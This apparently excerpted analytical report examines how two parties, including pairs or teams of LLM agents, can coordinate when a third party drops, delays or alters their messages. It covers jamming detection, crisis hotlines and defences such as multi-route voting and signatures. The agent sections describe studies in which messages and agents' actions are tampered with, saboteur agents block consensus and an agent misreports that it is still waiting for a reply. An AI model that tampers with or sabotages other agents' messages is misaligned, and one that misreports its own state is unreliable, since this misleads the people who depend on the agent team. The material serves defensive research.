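A weaker jammer is much harder to detect. Suppose it raises losses only from 5% to 10%. Each loss now doubles the odds of an attack, and each delivery lowers them by about 5%. During an attack, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.021 per message. Going from odds of 1 in 100 to even odds requires a rise of 4.6, which takes about 220 messages.

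How long it takes to collect 220 messages depends on the channel. *Learning to Detect and Mitigate Cross-layer Attacks in Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Restuccia and colleagues, 2017) simulated a weak jammer that raised the share of wrong bits from 3.84% to 9.84%, and detected it by updating the odds of jamming after each bit. By the same arithmetic, about 130 bits would raise the probability of jamming from 1% to 50%, and a radio can send those in a fraction of a second. Commanders who exchange two messages a day would need almost four months to collect 220.

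### Outages that come in bursts

The calculation above treats ordinary losses as independent, but real outages often last a while. If a storm or a power cut stopped the first message, it will probably stop the next one too.

Keep the ordinary loss rate at 5%, but suppose that after one ordinary loss the next message also fails half the time, or 80% of the time. The jammer behaves as before. North's probability of an attack is then:

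| Losses in a row | Independent losses | Next one fails 50% of the time | Next one fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 72% | 21% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 29% | 14% |

In the last column, a second loss is just as likely in an ordinary outage as under attack, so North learns nothing from it. A commander who assumed the losses were independent would be 98% sure of sabotage when the right figure was 14%. Spacing the messages out helps if outages are short, because an outage that stops one message is less likely to last until the next. But the two sides may not have time to do this.

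### One decisive message

If the ring leaves routine traffic alone and blocks only South's confirmation on the night of the stand-down, North has only one lost message as evidence. Even if the ring was certain to block that message, North's suspicion of jamming rises from 1% to only 17%.

North's view of the ring's motives matters more here than any count. If North thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of an attack on this particular message, and that an attack would work 80% of the time, losing the message raises the probability of an attack to 87%. North would have to base the 30% estimate on informers, past behaviour or knowledge of who profits.

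A recording of noise at the right moment would be better evidence of jamming than a missing message. But it would not show that South had sent anything, because South might have changed its mind and stayed silent while the ring jammed the channel.

Timing can expose a disruptor who strikes more than once. Suppose the two sides exchange 100 messages, of which five are decisive, and exactly five go missing. That is an ordinary loss rate. If the missing five are the decisive five, however, the chance of an accidental match is about one in 75 million, assuming any five messages were equally likely to fail. North should therefore check which messages failed as well as how many. (Decisive messages may also share an innocent weakness, such as being longer or all going out at dawn.)

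### Effective jamming and hidden jamming

A jammer has to disrupt less to stay hidden. An and Weber analyze this trade-off for Wi-Fi, where devices listen first and send only if the channel seems free, but a reactive jammer transmits when it detects another device sending.

A jammer that transmits over other signals would be easy to spot if ordinary devices never did the same, but sometimes they do. Two laptops at opposite ends of a building may both reach the access point without being able to detect each other. Engineers call them hidden terminals, and their accidental collisions look much like jamming. A jammer that transmits only over other signals can still be identified, because even a hidden terminal sometimes starts sending when the channel is quiet.

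An and Weber's more careful jammer copies this behaviour. Its two settings control how often it sends when the channel sounds free and how often it sends over a signal it can hear. If it always sends in the first case and never in the second, it behaves exactly like an honest device, so it is perfectly hidden but useless as a jammer. In their simulations, the best strategy was to behave like an honest device when the channel was free and to jam only as often as needed to cause the desired disruption.

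The detector records when each device starts and stops, and estimates whether an honest device or a jammer would be more likely to produce that sequence. The risk of missing a jammer falls with longer observation, but it falls more slowly when the jammer closely imitates an honest device. The detector did much worse when it had only examples of honest behaviour to learn from, which is all anyone has when facing a new jammer.

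*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) models a jammer that learns this balance by trial and error. The jammer gains from disruption and loses whenever it infers that its target has noticed. The target responds to an attack by moving to another channel, and the jammer then wastes time searching for it. The jammer can't see the alarm, so it must guess from what the target does next. If North visibly changes its behaviour after an alarm, the ring can learn how much jamming North will detect.

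Jamming can also look like a poor link. *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* (Ugrinovskii and Langbort, 2017) studies an attacker who interferes with commands on their way to a machine. In an earlier model, the attacker did the most damage by blocking commands whenever the machine's state crossed certain thresholds, but a controller that detected this pattern could be certain of an attack. Ugrinovskii and Langbort instead let the attacker choose between links that each lose some commands at random, for example by diverting traffic onto a worse path. They find conditions under which the attacker does the most damage by choosing between the links at random. The attack then looks like an unreliable connection, so the attacker no longer has to do less damage to stay hidden.

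Zhang and colleagues study an attack in which a weak jammer makes one link slightly worse so that the network reroutes traffic through a relay the attacker controls. In their simulations, a jammer with a hundredth of a legitimate device's power could divert a significant amount of data this way. Britain gained a similar advantage by cutting Germany's cables in 1914.

### When only one side knows

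Even if North has good instruments and is sure that someone is jamming the link, it doesn't know whether South is sure. In King and colleagues' model, only the listener can hear the noise, so a sender can't tell that its message is being jammed. If the ring jams North's receiver, South may notice only that North hasn't answered.

North could report the attack, but the report has to cross the same link, so the two sides would face the two generals problem again.

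Better detectors help less than one might expect. Suppose North and South each use the untrained method from Gopal and colleagues' study, on a link where jamming is present 1% of the time and always affects both receivers. If the detectors' errors are otherwise independent, South's alarm has only about a 22% chance of sounding when North's does. If jamming is present half the time, the chance is 85%, still below the 92% needed in the harsh stand-down game. It would therefore be too risky for either commander to rely on one alarm when the response is safe only if both sides make it.

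Pooling measurements can reduce errors. In *Cooperative Jamming Detection Using Low-Rank Structure of Received Signal Matrix* (2025), using more sensors makes missed attacks less likely. In Sen and colleagues' method, the neighbours of a suspected relay compare observations before accusing it. But both methods work only if the observers can share their measurements. *JamShield* (2025), a detection system tested against constant, random and reactive jammers, explicitly assumes that its collector can still gather readings and pass them on during an attack, which two commanders on either side of a jammed valley can't assume.

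The exception is interference that both sides can observe. If a loud noise fills every channel across the valley, and each commander knows the other has a working receiver within range, each can infer that the other hears it and is drawing the same conclusion. As with the announcement in the classroom, both sides learn at once that the silence may not be a refusal. A careful ring would avoid this by placing a weak transmitter close to one commander's receiver, where the other can't hear it.

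## Experiments with AI agents whose messages are lost or altered

When the two sides are LLM agents, researchers can record every message both as sent and as received. They can then see which messages were lost or altered and what each agent did next, information that commanders and historians never have in full. In most experiments so far, though, the researchers chose in advance which messages to disrupt, so the results apply more directly to ordinary loss than to sabotage.

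### Faults injected on a schedule

The largest study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as shopping on a test website, administering a test website, and repairing software. The agents were teammates who risked nothing by trusting each other, so the results are evidence about teamwork and only indirectly about truces.

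A program intercepted messages between the agents. It could drop a message, hold it past its deadline, replace it with an outdated one, change its content or remove part of it. It interfered at one of three points: the request for work, the result from a website or tool, or the handoff of finished evidence to the agent that checked it or made the final decision. In comparison runs, the same program passed along every message without interfering.

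Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% ended in failure. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run carries on without any immediate rejection or stop and only fails later. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% |
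| The content has changed | 26.3% |
| An outdated message arrives | 10.0% |
| The request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

Agents tend to notice when a whole message is missing because one of them is waiting for it, but a message that has lost a paragraph looks like any other. If South's acceptance lost the words "provided you pull back your guns first", North would think South had accepted unconditionally.

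The 76.2% partly reflects strict scoring, since some runs needed the expected evidence as well as the right answer to count as a success. In one example, the team's answer was correct, but three required pieces of evidence had been lost along the way and the checking agent hadn't objected.

An agent can also notice that a message is missing without knowing why. In a separate set of runs with no opponent, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network and recorded what the agents saw. Packet loss, irregular delays, a temporary break in the network and a reset connection could all appear to the agent as a timeout. A fixed delay looked like a late message in 58% of runs and a timeout in 42%. An agent that sees only a timeout can't tell which of these faults caused it.

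### Why a second path helped

The team's layout made a large difference to how often it succeeded after a fault. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to the agent that decides. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates to the worker and gets the evidence back. The flat layout is the sequential one with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. After a fault, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

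The extra link accounts for nearly all of this. It carried a copy of the evidence from before the point where the program interfered, so a fault at the handoff did not affect that copy. When the evidence was lost at the handoff, switching from the sequential to the flat layout raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, switching made a difference of less than one point because both links depended on the same missing information.

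The 53.0% figure also depends on the mix of faults. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred at the handoff, where the flat layout has its advantage. If the researchers had spread the faults evenly over the three points, the gap between layouts would have been smaller.

On 1,408 matched cases, switching models fixed only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, compared with 19.3% to 27.0% for switching to the flat layout. The comparison covered only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. A much stronger model might do better, for example by asking again, but it still couldn't use evidence it never received.

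Some teams got a second chance without an extra link, because agents in the website administration tasks often looked up several tables in a row. One result went missing in 110 sequential and hierarchical runs. In 82 of these, the team later received another table, and 74 of those teams succeeded. The 28 teams that didn't receive another table all failed.

The average success rate of 53.0% for flat teams is a poor guide to how they would fare against an opponent, who would not follow the researchers' schedule. Changed content caused only 3.1% of these teams' software repair runs to fail, while missing content caused all of them to fail. In the shopping tasks, changed content caused 99.6% of runs to fail and missing content caused 53.0% to fail. An opponent who picked the worse of these two faults for each kind of task would have made flat teams fail at least 97.7% of the time in four of the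 five kinds.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to sabotage, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejected bad evidence and fetched a fresh copy. Sequential teams with the check succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handoff. When it also affected the fresh copy, sequential teams never succeeded, but flat teams still succeeded in all 18 runs. When it affected every path, both layouts failed every time.

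The timing of message losses matters as well as their number. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four LLM-controlled defenders guarding an area against LLM-controlled intruders. When messages were lost independently at random, no team's intrusion rate changed by more than two percentage points. When the same average loss came in bursts, the rate rose by ten points, or about six more intrusions in 60 games, for the team that took orders from one commander. The rate for a team that divided tasks by auction changed by at most five points under any network condition. The intruders did not choose which messages were lost.

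Sending each message twice helps against random loss. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) gave simple scripted agents directions over a link that randomly lost 80% of messages. The agents reached 10.0% of their destinations when the sender sent each message once, and 21.9% when it sent each message twice. A third party reading the messages could still drop both copies.

### When agents' actions are reversed

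Zhou and colleagues tampered only with messages, but the experiment in *Be Careful Who You Trust* also tampered with the agents' choices. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models and played a repeated stag hunt with the same payoffs as the mild stand-down game. Agents took turns announcing an action and a reason, and each could read all earlier announcements. For some agents, a program reversed the action before the others saw it, had the same model write a plausible reason for the new action, and used the reversed action to decide the result.

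With five players, of whom three had to cooperate, the outcomes were:

| Agents whose actions the program reversed | Success by original choices | Success by executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| One of five (20%) | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five (80%) | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall to 12% follows directly from the number of choices the program reverses. If all five agents choose to cooperate and the program reverses two of their choices, three cooperators remain and the group succeeds. Reversing three leaves only two cooperators, so the group fails however much the agents trust one another. With four reversed, a group could succeed only if at least two of those four agents had originally refused to cooperate.

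The fall from 97% to 78% is better evidence of how the agents responded to the false reports. It is still an imperfect measure, because the researchers ran no five-player games without corruption for comparison.

Someone who controls only the channel can send false reports but can't reverse anyone's actions. If the ring falsely told North that South was staying armed, South's troops would still be disarmed. The 12% figure therefore overstates what a disruptor could do by altering messages alone. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a condition with false reports and genuine actions.

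The agents' choices tracked the reports they saw. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when all of the earlier reports were cooperative than when none were. This is an association, since the agents' shared history could have affected both the reports and the choices. The agents also behaved roughly as if they cooperated once they were confident enough that others would. If the others decide independently, an agent in this game should cooperate when it thinks each of the four others is at least 39% likely to, because there is then at least an even chance that two or more of them will. Threshold rules of this kind, applied to the public reports, matched 83 to 85% of the agents' choices, though only about 62% for Llama-3.1-8b, the weakest match.

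The experiment can't show whether agents are able to recognise corruption, because nobody told them it was possible. The instructions asked them to consider whether they trusted the other players, but not whether they trusted the channel. An agent's only memory was the public record, so even an agent whose own action the program had reversed had no way to discover the change. An agent that knew exactly whose reports the program reversed could have reversed them again and recovered all the original information.

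### What agents do when they suspect trouble

Telling agents about a threat creates a different problem, since the warning may change their behaviour even if nothing goes wrong. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player game, cooperation almost vanished when agents learned that some messages were hidden from them. But the researchers also told the agents to consider what the unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate, which comes close to suggesting that it wasn't.

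*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Groups of agents had to agree on one number, and the agents had no preference for any particular number. With the larger of two Qwen models and no saboteurs present, groups reached a valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when their instructions said that everyone was honest. When the instructions said that saboteurs might be present, the rate was 59.1% and agreement took about twice as long. Some of this gap may come from the reassurance in the first set of instructions rather than the warning in the second. Most failures occurred because the group ran out of time, which would be enough for a disruptor who only needs to prevent agreement before a deadline.

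Different models can also respond in opposite ways to the same treatment. El Mir and colleagues ran some two-player games in which one player always promised to cooperate and never did. Mixtral permanently stopped cooperating in all nine of its games against this partner, while Qwen did so in none of its eleven. The deception came from the partner rather than a third party, but the difference between the models is a reason to be wary of any result based on only one.

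Agents often have evidence of a problem and don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent teams. In 72% of them, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An LLM labelled the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents catch such errors and recover.

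In one example, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex but sent its question to someone else. For the next 81 turns, until the run ended, it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. No third party interfered, and the agent never checked whether its message had gone to the right person.

### Scoring messages and ranking links

Someone who alters messages in transit can mislead a team of AI agents even when every agent in it is honest. He, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most software for running such teams lets agents act on messages without verifying them. The agents may not question the messages themselves, either. *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of how well LLM agents coordinate over a network, found that they generally accepted what their neighbours sent and sometimes failed to question mistakes.

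One response is to score each message before an agent acts on it. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score messages for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and writing quality. They take the scores from a model's attention weights, internal numbers that show how much the model draws on each part of its input. These scores separated good messages from bad ones more clearly than asking GPT-4o to rate them did. A model's internal state may therefore contain evidence of a problem that is missing from its answer.

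Such scores cannot help with a missing message, which has no content to score. They may not help much with a good forgery either. "We will stay armed tomorrow" is clear, relevant and consistent, and North can't look up whether it is true. The system also tracks how trustworthy each agent's messages have been. If the ring were altering South's messages, South would be rated less trustworthy, as the ring wants.

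Another approach is to watch the links where interference would do the most harm. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, found that a fifth of the links in their agent teams accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. They rank links without seeing any attack, using the shape of the network and how much the team's accuracy falls when a link is removed or its messages are blanked. In a customer service team, watching the top tenth of links in this ranking covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random, but still missed about two-thirds of them.

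With two agents and a single link, the method has nothing to rank. It becomes relevant if each side is a team in which one agent negotiates and another passes on the order to stand down. The link whose disruption does the most damage might then be inside South's own camp.

Some defences work only in larger groups. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had agents try to agree on a number while saboteurs pushed for extreme values. With 15 honest agents and two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed in one run out of ten. When a program removed the most extreme proposals before the agents saw them, they agreed in all ten. Two commanders could not use this defence because they have no majority against which to judge what is extreme. The experiment also assumed that every message arrived.

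### The missing experiment

Several searches found no experiment in which two LLM agents try to confirm a deal while an opponent chooses which of their messages to drop. In the closest studies, Zhou and colleagues dropped messages on a schedule, Ullah and colleagues dropped them at random, and Berdoz and colleagues included saboteurs that could not suppress messages.

The software needed for these experiments already exists. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a program that checks, forwards and logs each message between two negotiating agents. In an experiment, an opponent could decide which messages to forward. Researchers would have to turn off the usual protections against message loss, such as the acknowledgements and automatic retries in *LLM-X* (2026), a message exchange for personal AI agents. Otherwise, the software would recover many of the lost messages before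 the agents noticed they were missing.

Two agents would play North and South in the mild or the harsh stand-down game. Each could send up to three messages at any time before a deadline, and then each would choose privately whether to stand down. Each agent would know whether its own side wanted a truce, which would be the case 80% of the time. Some sides need to be unwilling because otherwise silence would never mean refusal, and an agent that always stood down would seem to have good judgment. In the mild game, an 80% chance that the other side is willing is enough to justify standing down without any message, provided that willing sides do stand down. If coordination still collapsed in that game, it would point to fear more than to missing information.

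The opponent could drop at most two of the six messages, and would earn a reward whenever two willing sides failed to stand down together. If it could drop all of them, no procedure would work and the researchers would learn little about the agents. The main comparison needs four conditions:

| Who decides which messages go missing | What the comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Nobody | (baseline) |
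| Chance, with as many losses as in a live opponent's games | The effect of losing messages at all |
| A recording of which messages a live opponent dropped in another game | The effect of which messages go missing |
| A live opponent who reads the messages | The effect of reacting to what the agents write |

Within each condition, a third of the pairs would be told nothing about loss, a third that up to two messages might go missing by accident, and a third that an opponent might drop up to two. The notices should be equally long, contain no leading questions, and go to pairs whether or not the notices are true. Researchers need this design to separate the damage a warning does from the damage an opponent does.

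The main measure would be how often two willing sides both stand down. Researchers should also count how often one stands down alone, since that outcome is worth −20 in the harsh game. To measure recognition, they could ask each agent privately, just before it chooses, how likely it is that an opponent dropped a message. They would then pair each game in which messages were lost by chance with one in which a live opponent dropped the same number, and count how often the agent gave a higher probability in the game with the opponent. Guessing would score 50%. They should leave the question out of half the games, because asking it may cause suspicion.

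Two benchmarks would make the results easier to interpret. One is a program that is given the same information as the agent, plus a description of how both kinds of loss behave, and calculates the probability of sabotage. If the program scores only 55%, an agent that scores 55% is doing as well as the information allows. The other is a scripted pair in which a willing North sends its offer three times and a willing South then sends its acceptance three times. This pair would always succeed because the opponent can't stop all three copies of either message. If agents had been told the opponent's limit and still did worse, the cause would be poor strategy.

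The opponent should also play trial games before the experiment and keep notes on what worked. The people whom researchers paid to prevent agreement in the colour game were surprisingly restrained, and an LLM in the same role might be too.

Two games, four conditions and three notices make 24 combinations. Each combination needs about 390 willing pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in joint stand-downs from 60% to 50%, or about 610 games once those with unwilling sides are included. The total is roughly 14,600 games for each model tested, about half the number of runs in Zhou and colleagues' study.

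If pairs do as badly after a false warning as against a live opponent, a disruptor might only need to spread a rumour. If a live opponent does more damage than a recording of one, the live opponent benefits from reading the messages, and the two sides would have a reason to encrypt them.

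## Designs that keep two sides coordinated under attack

Encryption would stop the smuggling ring from reading the commanders' messages, but the ring could still block them. Most designs for crisis communication are meant to get messages through and show who sent them, but fewer specify what each side should do when no message arrives.

### A promise to report interference

The United States and the Soviet Union worked on part of this problem during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Both governments worried that a malfunction or an unauthorized act could start a nuclear war. One working group considered what each government should tell the other after an incident, and another considered how to improve the hotline between Washington and Moscow. They signed an agreement on each subject on 30 September 1971.

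Article 3 of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if they find signs of interference with those systems or related communications. The duty applies whenever the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them.

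Suppose an American warning radar goes dead during a crisis. Article 3 gives Washington a reason to call Moscow without accusing it or admitting weakness, and Moscow can reply that its own radars are failing too. This helps when only one side knows about the jamming, if a message can still get through.

The agreement makes the hotline the main channel for urgent notices and names no substitute if the hotline fails. Each government decides for itself whether interference is serious enough to report. The agreement also has no rule for what to conclude if no report comes, and a government that caused the interference could keep quiet.

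The two countries have had more practice with routine notices. Article 4 requires each to give advance warning of certain missile launches. A later protocol, held by the United Nations, routes these warnings through the countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) cites the centers' daily exchanges as good practice. Daily use tests the equipment and staff well, but it can't show how either government would treat a report of interference in a crisis.

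### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) sorts hotline failures into four kinds. Operational failures come from poor maintenance or rehearsal, adversarial failures from deliberate attack, institutional failures from procedures and behaviour that keep people from using the line, and accidental failures from unexpected breakdowns.

The institute, an American think tank, is also developing CATALINK, a backup hotline for the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Grosse (2020), in *Security Through Simplicity Podcast*, describes the aim as a system strong enough to resist well-resourced adversaries but simple enough for rival countries to review. It has three parts:

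- The Puck is a small computer that encrypts and sends short text messages.
- The Broker chooses a path for each message. As Wehsener and Mishra (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications*, explain, it uses normal links when they work and a backup network when they don't.
- The backup network, called ROCCS, is a worldwide mesh of radio nodes that pass messages to one another and work around any node that fails.

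The designers want CATALINK to survive jamming, hacking, power cuts and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. They also expect attackers to impersonate leaders or hide flaws in the hardware. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, each country would therefore build its own devices from a public design, and any two leaders would have to exchange encryption keys in person before they could message each other.

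The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) set out the original design, including several features that would make silence easier to interpret. The backup network would carry encrypted traffic all the time, so a sudden burst of activity wouldn't reveal an important message to an attacker. A daily test message would reveal a long outage before a crisis began. The sender would get a receipt only when the recipient's Puck decrypted the message, so a leader who got a receipt but no answer would know the message had been delivered, but a missing receipt would be as ambiguous as a missing confirmation in the siege.

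CATALINK's designers estimated that it would take about ten minutes, at best, to start the device, write and send a message, and decrypt and translate it at the other end, so an offer and a reply would take about twenty minutes. Leaders could save time by agreeing beforehand on a set of translated messages, including distress codes to warn that someone had compromised the system.

In 2020 the designers expected to build a prototype Puck within a year for $10–12 million, and to launch the network with nine to fourteen states within two years. Progress has been much slower. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that in November 2024 engineers and policy experts were still discussing which kinds of mesh network might work. They advised the Institute for Security and Technology to seek technical feedback from Russia and China. The institute's *Crossed Wires and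 Rising Escalations* (2026) still calls CATALINK a blueprint. According to the institute, prototype code is public and German and Swiss government support runs through 2027. Nobody yet knows how much jamming the finished network could withstand.

The institute has tested the need for such a system more than the system itself. At an exercise in Geneva in February 2026, diplomats and technical experts played the leaders of four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose communication links had failed after damage to undersea cables. As the failures mounted, the players found it harder and harder to tell deception from accidental breakdown. Intermediaries helped authenticate messages but could add long delays.

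A better device helps only if states are willing to answer it. At the 2023 workshop that Wehsener and Mishra describe, some participants suggested that certain states don't want open channels because they gain an advantage from the risk of war. Others worried that signals would become confused on a line shared by several countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* acknowledges that the system needs support from most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them. China has argued that better crisis communication should wait until broader security conditions improve, an argument Steins sees as a way of delaying engagement.

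Two sides can misunderstand each other even when the line between them works. Steins gives an example from the line that American and Russian forces used to avoid clashes in Syria. Russia warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians misread this reply and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. Steins suggests that Russia's earlier use of the line for ambiguous threats had made both sides doubt what they heard on it.

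The jammer could also be one of the two governments. In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, a paper on nuclear command systems, Bracken (2020) urges the United States to treat attacks meant to disrupt communications as a distinct category. Bracken warns that armed forces plan to attack an enemy's communications without considering how this could escalate the conflict. A government might then destroy the link it needs to end the war.

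### MIRROR and the majority vote

AI agents often exchange messages through companies that can read and change them. Encryption between an agent and such a company doesn't prevent this, because the company has to decrypt the message before passing it on. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each message over several routes and accepting it only if a majority of the routes deliver the same version.

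With five routes, the method works as follows:

1. North's agent writes one message and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message.
2. Three routes carry the message and the digest. The other two carry only the digest, to save bandwidth.
3. South's agent waits for a fixed time and counts matching digests. A route that delivers nothing still counts as one of the five.
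4. If at least three digests match, South accepts the message that fits them. Otherwise it rejects the message.

The protection comes entirely from the vote, because anyone who changes "stand down" to "stay armed" can also compute a correct digest for the new message.

The number of routes therefore matters less than who controls them. Suppose three providers carry two, two and one of the five routes:

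| Providers the ring controls | Honest routes left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One with two routes | 3 | South accepts the real message |
| The one with a single route | 4 | South accepts the real message |
| One with two routes and the one with a single route | 2 | The ring can forge or block the message |
| Both with two routes | 1 | The ring can forge or block the message |

If one provider carries all five routes, the ring can send five matching forgeries by controlling that provider alone. Fifty routes through the same provider would be no safer. Lun and colleagues' rule is that no single provider, region or organization should carry a majority of the routes. This can be hard to follow because two companies may secretly depend on the same network.

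In tests of MIRROR with five routes, every attack failed when the attacker controlled one or two routes and succeeded when it controlled three or more. Without MIRROR, the same attacks succeeded on every programming task in one of the agent systems tested. Lun and colleagues point out that the jump in attack success from 0% to 100% follows from the voting rule, so the test mainly checks that their software works as designed. The attacker altered messages but didn't drop them, so the only evidence that MIRROR resists blocking is a proof.

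Another defense used a separate language model to judge whether each message looked suspicious. The judge stopped nearly all the attacks in most tests, but in one set of tests it rejected 44.2% of honest outputs. A truce that depended on such a judge could fail even without an attack, because the judge might block honest messages between the two sides.

All five test routes shared one backend, so the experiment couldn't show whether routes through different providers fail independently. MIRROR also assumes that both agents are honest. If the ring has taken over South's agent, all five routes will deliver whatever the ring writes.

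The software also can't tell an honest route that has failed from a hostile one. If the ring controls two routes and an ordinary fault stops a third, only two honest digests remain and South rejects the message. This blocks the truce, though the ring still can't get a forgery accepted. MIRROR also replaces routes that disagree with the majority, and Lun and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by slowing honest routes until the software drops them.

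### What signatures add

A digital signature is a stronger defence against forgery. North signs each message with a secret key, and South checks it with a matching public key. The ring can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, so South needs only one genuine copy and no vote. Lun and colleagues agree that signatures are better where the two sides can manage the keys. They designed MIRROR for cases where managing keys is too much work, or where agents might leak them.

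Signatures also make blocking harder when a message goes out over several routes. In the arrangement above, the ring can block a majority vote by controlling two of the three providers, but it has to control all three to block a signed message. Signatures also help with ordinary failures. If each provider is down 5% of the time, independently of the others, the vote fails for about one message in 140, while a signed message fails only when all three providers are down, about one time in 8,000.

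But if the ring blocks every copy, a signature can't get the message through, and North's silence looks the same as it would without signatures. The ring can also replay an old message that North signed, so each message needs a number and a date.

A signature can help a disruptor who wants to expose a deal. Zimmermann could have denied his telegram, but a leaked offer with North's signature would be hard to disown. The original CATALINK design has each pair of leaders share a secret key instead. Either leader could have written any message sealed with that key, so the recipient can trust that the other leader sent it but would struggle to prove that to outsiders.

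### Choosing what silence means

Suppose two commanders have agreed to stand down at dawn and must decide what a missing message will mean. If a missing confirmation cancels the deal, a third party can keep both sides armed by blocking just one.

The opposite rule is to proceed unless a cancellation arrives. When both sides still want the truce, the ring has no message to block. But if South changes its mind, the ring can stop the cancellation and leave North to stand down alone.

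If the ring stops every cancellation, North should proceed only if the chance that South changes its mind is below one twelfth in the harsh game, or one half in the mild one. The same limits apply to losing a single unconfirmed offer. The rule suits two sides who already trust each other a good deal, or who wouldn't lose much by acting alone.

A known smuggling ring also gives a dishonest partner an excuse. South can cheat, then claim that it sent a cancellation and the ring stopped it, which makes others less likely to blame South. Suppose that, unlike in the original game, an armed South would get 5 if North disarmed, but would lose 3 if others blamed it for cheating. Keeping the deal gives South 4, so South does better on average by cheating whenever the chance of blame is below one third.

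The commanders could agree that a cancellation counts only if the sender has a signed receipt for it. South could then no longer use a lost message as an excuse. But if South cancelled in good faith and the ring blocked the message or the receipt, South would have to stand down against its better judgment or take the blame.

A neutral mediator makes receipts easier to get. South could send its cancellation to the mediator, who would record the time and pass it on. If both sides sign their messages, the mediator can withhold a message but can't forge one. The ring might still cut the mediator off from North. If every route runs through the mediator, capturing the mediator has the same effect as capturing the only provider.

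Deadlines help most against a ring that can't jam for long. The jammer described earlier could block a channel for 2 hours and 47 minutes. If South has to send any cancellation by midnight for a stand-down at six, and keeps repeating it, at least one copy will arrive before three. If none has arrived by six, South didn't cancel. This arrangement fails if the ring can jam all night or seizes South's transmitter.

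The two sides have to agree on all of these rules before the ring starts to interfere. Neither side can safely change what silence means during an outage, because the message announcing the change might not arrive. The in-person key exchange that CATALINK requires would be a good time to settle the rules, since both sides would hear the same terms together. Steins proposes that governments agree on some of them now, including a commitment to answer crisis lines at any hour.

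### Why small steps don't always help

If standing down all at once is too dangerous, the commanders could do it in stages. In the harsh game, compared with staying armed, each commander gains 2 if both stand down and loses 22 by standing down alone. If they split this into ten equal steps, each commander gains 0.2 from a step both take and loses 2.2 by taking a step alone.

North now loses a tenth as much if a step fails, but it also gains a tenth as much if the step succeeds. It therefore still needs to be 2.2/(2.2 + 0.2), or 92%, sure that South will act too. If North is only 85% sure, it won't take even the first step.

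The threshold falls only if the first step reduces the loss from acting alone by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain from acting together. Suppose the step still gains each side 0.2 if both take it, but a side that takes it alone loses only 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and North can go ahead.

The danger remains because the steps after the first together carry a possible gain of 1.8 and a possible loss of 21.5. Their combined threshold is 92.3%, slightly above the original 91.7%, so North will complete the stand-down only if the first step makes it more confident.

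Whether the plan works depends on how often an unwilling South would take the first step anyway. Suppose a willing South always takes it and an unwilling South does so 20% of the time. Seeing the step then raises North's confidence that South is willing from 85% to 97%. If an unwilling South would always take the step, North learns nothing from it and goes no further. With these figures, the plan works as long as unwilling sides take the first step less than about 47% of the time.

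The same feature that makes a step safe for North also makes it easy for South to fake. Similarly, North loses less if it can quickly undo its step, but South can undo its own step too, so seeing South take it reassures North less. More steps also give the ring more chances to interfere. If it has a 5% chance of wrecking each of ten steps, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

### A combined procedure

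Suppose North and South each use an LLM agent to exchange messages and pass on orders. The procedure below combines the designs and arguments above, and nobody has tested it. Ordinary code should enforce the timetable, because El Mir and colleagues' agents almost stopped cooperating when they learned that some messages were hidden.

1. Before the ring has reason to interfere, the people responsible for the agents meet in person. They exchange signing keys and agree on the timetable, the meaning of silence, and routes through at least three independent providers.
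2. On the first morning, each agent sends a signed and dated "ready" or "cancel" over every route. The messages are encrypted and have the same length, so the ring can't tell them apart. Cancelling at this stage carries no penalty.
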